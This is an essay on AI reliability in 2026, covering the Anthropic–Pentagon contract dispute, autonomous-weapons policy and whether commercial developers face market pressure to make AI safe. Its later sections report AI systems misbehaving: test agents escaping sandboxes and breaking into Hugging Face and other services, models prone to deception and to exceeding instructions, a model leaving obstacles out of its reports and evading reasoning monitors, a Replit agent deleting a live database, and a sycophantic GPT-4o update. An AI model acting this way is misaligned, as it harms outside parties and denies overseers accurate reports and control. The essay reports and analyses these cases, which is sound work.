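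Anthropic's contracts had never covered the mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Negotiations followed, but Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either use, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

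On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive refused to drop the limits. He objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and he thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

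Amodei gave no error rates, so outsiders cannot check his claim. The claim also covers only frontier models, which are very large general-purpose programs. He did not say that the small, specialised software in a Phalanx gun or a drone with terminal guidance is unreliable.

The next day President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Amodei had already called the Pentagon's threats contradictory, because it was also threatening to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards, which implied that Claude was essential.

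Hegseth relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court:

| | Law on military purchasing (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
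| Ruling | 27 August 2026: the judge set the designation aside | 25 September 2026: the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks this designation | The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude |

The Californian judge found that good-faith limits in a contract did not make Anthropic an adversary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's evidence that "the record is slim". In April, the D.C. judges had refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

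In September two of the three judges held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it under the act. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law concerned what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that her colleagues' reading would let the government punish any contractor that enforces limits the government dislikes.

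Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the judges on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned several rulings of this kind since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

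The September ruling depended on what a supplier may restrict, and neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The dispute is also not evidence that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in charge of a weapon. The Pentagon's defenders describe a disagreement about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

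A supplier's ability to switch a model off or retrain it to refuse an order is also a reliability problem, because every system that depends on the model may fail at the same moment. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 5% chance of withdrawing in a crisis. If three suppliers make that decision independently, the chance that all of them withdraw is one in 8,000. The Pentagon could therefore have reduced this danger by buying from several companies, without banning one.

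Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion before finding its reasons. They also argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their argument is strong on reliability in particular, because the supplier knows the model better than anyone, and a customer that punishes warnings may get fewer of them.

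With the ban, Hegseth put control over the supplier ahead of speed. He had demanded the newest models within 30 days of release, and then gave up those of a leading developer. His wish for control did not depend on evidence about how often the model makes mistakes.

### Memorandum 11 and the unfinished directive

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June, while the lawsuits were under way. It directs security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their products. No company may disable or materially change a system in service without the government's approval.

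The memorandum also asks for more reliability than Hegseth's strategy did. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, each give an assessment. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, summarises its standard in four parts:

- AI must be reliable enough to perform as required.
- It must be robust, so that it keeps working in conditions beyond those its makers expected.
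- Commanders must be able to steer it towards what they intend.
- People must be able to control it if its behaviour drifts.

Nguyen explains that in practice this means testing a system before deployment, monitoring it in use, and being able to cut it off when it goes wrong. He expects the government to build a test range and its own independent evaluations. Robustness, the opposite of brittleness, is the most demanding item for weapons because testers have to look for conditions that nobody has listed.

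Nguyen reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. Hegseth had ranked one above the other five months earlier, so officials working under both documents may have to choose which to follow. The president's order outranks his secretary's, but Hegseth's comes with monthly reports and a board that meets to remove obstacles, and officials tend to put orders with deadlines ahead of standards without them.

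Michael Horowitz, whose reliability argument recurs throughout this dispute, sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than the White House's language suggests. He approves of the memorandum's insistence that commanders remain accountable for AI, but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy that emphasises responsible AI. He also asks what the United States gains by depriving itself of Anthropic's technology.

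Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, it also requires a review every year after that. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 edition is still the public rule.

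The delay could mean that officials are taking care over the text, that they disagree, or that they have finished it but not made it public. The content of the text will matter more than its release date. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. That would bring some of the decision aids that worry Horowitz under the directive's reviews. A narrower definition or an easier waiver would subject fewer systems to those reviews, and either would be better evidence of a lowered standard than anything in Hegseth's strategy.

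### Faster approval of counter-drone weapons

Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows in more detail how he wants officials to treat delay. Drones had been flying over American bases, and commanders needed several approvals before they could use equipment to stop them. Under the new rules, a service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a change has created a new risk. Lawyers generally have ten days to finish a review. Officials can grant interim approval when tests indicate "low or manageable risk", according to the Pentagon announcement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer.

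An official who refuses a request has to explain the decision in writing. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected version, issued in November, told officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". This may correct a real bias, because someone who approves a weapon that then kills a bystander will face an inquiry, while someone who delays a request for a year usually will not. But the new rule could also overcorrect, since officials must now sign a record of each refusal, which a superior may question, but need no such record to approve a request.

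Sharing reviews saves time but can reduce the amount of evidence collected. If a service fires an interceptor 75 times without a stray shot, the true rate of stray shots could still be as high as about 4%. If three other services accept that result, the Pentagon learns nothing more. If each runs its own 75 trials without a stray shot, the pooled results lower the upper limit to about 1%. Some repeated reviews are only paperwork, but those that include new trials help a military discover rare failures.

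The memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons, and it does not permit compromises on safety. It shortens the approval process but keeps the tests, on which interim approval depends. The memorandum responds to a present threat, and critics of the race argument can fairly point out that leaving a base without defence against drones overhead is also unsafe.

### Project Agincourt

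On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, and Project Agincourt, a team with a year to prepare it. Owen West, who directed the Defense Innovation Unit, runs the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. In a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), they planned to nominate the commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027.

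The command is still a proposal. Trump can create it under existing law, according to National Law Review, but the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and Congress may have to approve the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants. West and Strasiser wrote that he could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

Agincourt is meant to bring soldiers, engineers and companies together in quick rounds of development. According to Military Times, the Pentagon will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat", and then decide which to expand. Exercises with ordinary troops are a good idea, since Golden Ram exposed faults in the Atlas that the engineers' own launches had not. But testing in combat, as already seen in Ukraine, reveals misses much sooner than it reveals strikes on the wrong vehicle.

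Testing is another difficulty, because a bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. The command would judge weapons that it had developed itself and wanted quickly. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport had a similar arrangement and spent years trusting its own faulty depth recorder. Agincourt gives a larger role than Newport did to the soldiers who will use the weapons, and if the reliability argument is right, they will complain about drones that fail them. However, West and Strasiser define success partly as "winning the cost exchange", and a cheap drone can do that even if it sometimes hits things it should not.

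### Doctrine and practice

The clearest official use of the race argument since January is in the military's targeting guidance, which the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the new text foresees systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The guidance also warns that the speed of war and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

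A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official presumably meant newer software, since older defensive weapons such as the Phalanx can select and strike targets on their own. If the statement is accurate, the American military uses much less autonomy than its rhetoric suggests. It used what it called advanced AI tools in its 2026 war with Iran, and maintained that people made the final decisions. The AI used in American combat therefore mostly advises people, which is the use that most worries Horowitz.

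The best public examples of weapons held back after trials are still the drones and boats that crashed or collided during Replicator. The Pentagon paused one of the contracts involved. Those decisions came before Hegseth's strategy, and nobody outside the Pentagon can yet tell whether the same faults would stop a programme under a board that exists to remove barriers.

The Army's experience may show whether military competition leads to the fielding of autonomy that is not reliable enough. On 1 October its acting secretary ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and obstacle-clearing equipment by the 2028 fiscal year, which begins on 1 October 2027, the day the new command is due to start work.

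## Whether demand for reliability restrains commercial AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The companies that Hegseth wanted to supply new models within 30 days of release also sell those models to banks, software firms and the public. These customers lose time and money when a model makes mistakes. Horowitz's argument about soldiers therefore has a commercial version, in which developers competing for buyers have to make their systems reliable because buyers pay for systems that work.

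Commercial developers do compete on reliability. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that operates desktop software, at half the price of its predecessor. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that, on a test of prompts that tend to cause mistakes, Terra made errors on 16.7% at a low-effort setting, down from 53.6% for the older model. At the highest setting the rate fell from about 22% to 4.3%. OpenAI suggested using Terra to read invoices and enter them into accounting software, a job in which a firm soon discovers wrong entries. OpenAI ran the test itself, and ordinary invoices should cause fewer errors than prompts picked for causing them. But a seller has little reason to publish such numbers unless it thinks buyers care about errors.

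### When a market rewards safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all working with OpenAI at the time, asked when the pursuit of profit makes an AI company careful. They describe pressure from regulators, from courts, which make companies pay for harm, and from customers, who pay less for products they think unsafe.

Customers can push developers toward reliability only if they can judge a product before they buy it or learn about its failures afterwards. Few buyers can inspect a neural network, and waiting for failures is dangerous if one could be catastrophic. Companies may also misjudge their own systems, because nobody can test every possible input.

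Customer demand for reliability also does not always protect people who are not customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger both drivers and pedestrians, so drivers' demand for working brakes protects pedestrians too. But a facial-recognition system can work perfectly for the police force that bought it and still be used to suppress political speech. Microsoft sells this technology and has asked for regulation of it, partly because a company that pays for safeguards may never recover the cost.

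Competition can weaken these incentives further by turning development into a race. Askell and colleagues ask why drug makers, who also gain from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers already make drug makers pay for most safety failures. They also acknowledge that being first may matter less than developers think, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

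Customers, like drone units, notice frequent failures much sooner than rare ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 firms each give an AI agent 10,000 tasks a year. (An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching files and sending messages.) If the agent fills in a form wrongly on one task in 20, every firm sees about 500 mistakes and can complain or switch suppliers. If it breaks into another company's computers on one task in a million, there will be about ten break-ins that year, and about 990 firms will have none. The other ten may not find out that their agent was responsible.

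Lawsuits could make developers pay for such harm. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, think tort law (the law on compensation for harm) can push AI companies towards safer practices, but they would choose regulation if they had to pick one. One limit of lawsuits is that a company cannot lose more than it has. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at an estimated $16 trillion, and suggests that someone could use AI to spread an even more destructive virus. The $16 trillion is about 13 times the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was seeking to raise money in November 2026.

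Suppose a company worth $1.25 trillion runs a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $16 trillion. The expected harm is $1.6 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $125 million. A precaution that costs $500 million a year and halves that chance would save society an expected $800 million a year, but the company at most $62.5 million. A company that cared only about profit would not pay for it, even if it had no rivals.

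Insurers also treat visible failures and harm to outsiders differently. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out if an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start, which is easy to measure. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injuries and losses to other people. An insurer that excludes this harm has little reason to check whether its customers guard against it.

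### What buyers of AI agents want

Buyers say they want reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people. The term covered false statements, other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, studied 20 cases in depth, and found that reliability was the top difficulty in building agents. It also found that 68% of the agents carried out at most ten steps before a person had to step in. In 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, not only because of poor control of risks but also because of rising costs and unclear business value.

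Tests by Rabanser and colleagues help show whether this demand had made agents more reliable. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 research tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time.

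One of the researchers' measures is consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, it scores (2p − 1)² for that task, and the researchers average the scores across tasks. An agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20 scores 1, and its owner can learn to give those 20 tasks to a person. An agent that solves each task on four out of five attempts also succeeds 80% of the time, but it scores only 0.36, and its owner never knows which results to check.

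Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely in the research tasks. The agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased a request. Recent models were better at estimating how often they would succeed and broke fewer rules, but on the research tasks they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

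This is some evidence against the hopeful argument, since developers improved accuracy much faster than the reliability that buyers say they want. Programmers still adopted AI coding assistants widely because they review the code before using it. Checking the work makes up for the agent's faults, as extra missiles did for the Atlas, and this reduces the pressure on developers to fix them. The pressure should grow when firms want agents to work unsupervised. The study ends before Terra and other recent models, and it did not test how agents respond to deliberate attacks.

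Rabanser and colleagues left rule-breaking out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. In their formula, an agent that breaks a rule on one task in 100, and does the greatest possible harm each time, still scores 0.99 for safety. In the airline tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which passengers and airlines are likely to notice. The study also mentions an assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a customer's live database after being told not to, which gave the customer good reason to complain. A chatbot run by New York City gave businesses illegal advice that, if followed, would harm some people who had never used the chatbot, such as the businesses' employees.

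### The update that flattered its users

Users can sometimes change a developer's behaviour quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything they told it. Users posted examples online, many to make fun of it, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

But users had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI explained that it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This had weakened another training signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway, which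 it later called the wrong decision.

The case provides little evidence about racing, because OpenAI did not blame a rival for the decision. It does show a limit to the argument that customers demand reliability. A person who enjoys being agreed with has no reason to report a fault, even if the model is encouraging a bad decision or feeding anger at someone else. Users recognised the problem when they could compare many conversations in public. OpenAI could then act within three days, far faster than the Navy fixed the Mark 14 torpedo, because it runs the model on its own servers.

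### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in a new version in February 2026. Anthropic would no longer commit to stopping unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, and said it would publish safety goals and risk reports instead. It argued that if careful developers stop while less careful ones carry on, the world may become more dangerous.

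A company relaxed a written safety commitment and cited its competitors, as the race argument predicts. It also tied a pause to the size of its lead, which matches the leader's behaviour in the 2013 race model. Customers do not seem to have prevented this. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that same week, the Pentagon, as the customer, wanted fewer limits than Anthropic did.

A company can weaken its safety promises without weakening its precautions. Later in 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The company told another outlet that it delayed the training to strengthen safety. If that is right, Anthropic slowed down without being obliged to, although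 outsiders cannot tell how far this set it back against competitors.

### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

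OpenAI said it delayed its next model, Astra, because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that the model might be "Critical" in cybersecurity. A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's internal safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, require safeguards while such a model is still in development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

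OpenAI did not mention customers or regulators as reasons for the pause. Customers could hardly have demanded it, because the agents were still in testing and the harm was to other companies. But the break-in made headlines and may have damaged OpenAI's reputation with both groups, so its stated reasons may be incomplete.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring of the models uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With the same chips, a developer could therefore do about 83 monitored test runs in the time a rival did 100 unmonitored ones. Most customers would never see the difference, so a rival could skip the monitoring and lose few sales until something went wrong.

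OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level, on 3 September, after adding what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly stronger protections against harmful hacking. Later that month, an agent in training escaped an environment meant to have no internet access and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models again. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had cut many connections after the July break-in but kept some for services such as record-keeping and authentication. When OpenAI had its own agents attack these services, they found weaknesses in almost every one.

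OpenAI had therefore gone back to training before its barriers were sound. Competition may have hurried it, but it could also have gone back early because it overestimated its barriers. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company restarted on 1 October and now trains its frontier models without live internet access, giving them stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI says that training does not need the live internet, so this precaution may be much less of a burden than the monitoring.

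### The release OpenAI cancelled

In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The head of its safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributes the decision to concerns the company's researchers had raised.

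Staff and internal tests prompted the cancellation, but customers also had an interest in it. A firm that lets an agent into its accounts does not want it to do things nobody authorised or to misreport its work. A month later, OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Terra as more likely than its predecessor to stay within its task and admit when something had blocked it. The cancelled release is good evidence that a developer will hold back a model that might harm its customers, but weaker evidence that it will hold back one that would harm only other people.

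OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling 6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition with Anthropic for business customers and notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The timing alone does not show that OpenAI hurried.

The new model still had known faults. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI in effect accepted these defects, but it published them, whereas the Navy did not publish those of the Mark 14. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders cannot tell whether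 the new model was much better or whether OpenAI had become more willing to release a flawed one.

The evasion of monitoring matters more for the reliability argument than the incomplete reports. Customers will eventually discover that an agent did not finish a job, but few can tell when it has become harder to monitor, and OpenAI uses such monitoring to catch the behaviour that harms outsiders.

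### Employees and regulators

Employees can see faults that customers cannot. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that they also spread good practices between companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that, to seem a good fit, recruits may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them. He also objects that by staying at the frontier to set an example, Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster too.

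Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried by late November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios report based on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. They said that both companies had unreleased models that were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control in internal tests. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of even more advanced ones, but neither company announced a general halt.

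Keeping a model inside the laboratory would protect the public from misuse, but it would also remove the model from the market that is supposed to demand reliability. The developer could still use the model for its own research, and might tolerate faults that no customer would accept if the model made that research faster. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were inside a laboratory when they did so. Anthropic told Axios that holding a model back from release does not remove the risk.

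Regulators have had some influence, though it is hard to connect them with a particular pause. In May OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, adding that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements slow releases. The company can change its internal rules on its own, which it cannot do with the law. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but thinks a private company should not be the one to decide whether a dangerous product reaches the public.

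### Shared standards

OpenAI now also says it has trouble deciding alone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by 1 December, it says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which it does not quantify, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards that require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each new level of capability, so that more careful companies do not fall behind.

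Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that companies cooperate more readily when they trust one another, share large gains from cooperation and large losses from failure, lose little if a rival cheats, and gain little by cheating themselves. OpenAI's statement describes low trust and a large disadvantage for a company that acts alone. The July incident may have made developers more aware of the losses they share, since Hugging Face serves the whole industry and officials are likely to blame every developer for one company's accident. The proposal also suits OpenAI commercially, because a company that has already paid for precautions gains if its rivals have to pay for them too, but that does not make it a bad proposal.

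The standards would need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests relying mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI has published its models' progress on this measure, but outsiders cannot verify the figures because they come from OpenAI's own code. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

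Perplexity also reveals how capable a developer's models are, and the race models suggest that companies may cut safety further when they learn they are close. A rival deciding whether to pause would learn more from evidence about safeguards, such as how often a developer's monitors catch a misbehaving agent. OpenAI proposes that passing the first level should depend on how well people can monitor a model. It does not say who would check the results or what would happen to a company that failed and continued anyway.
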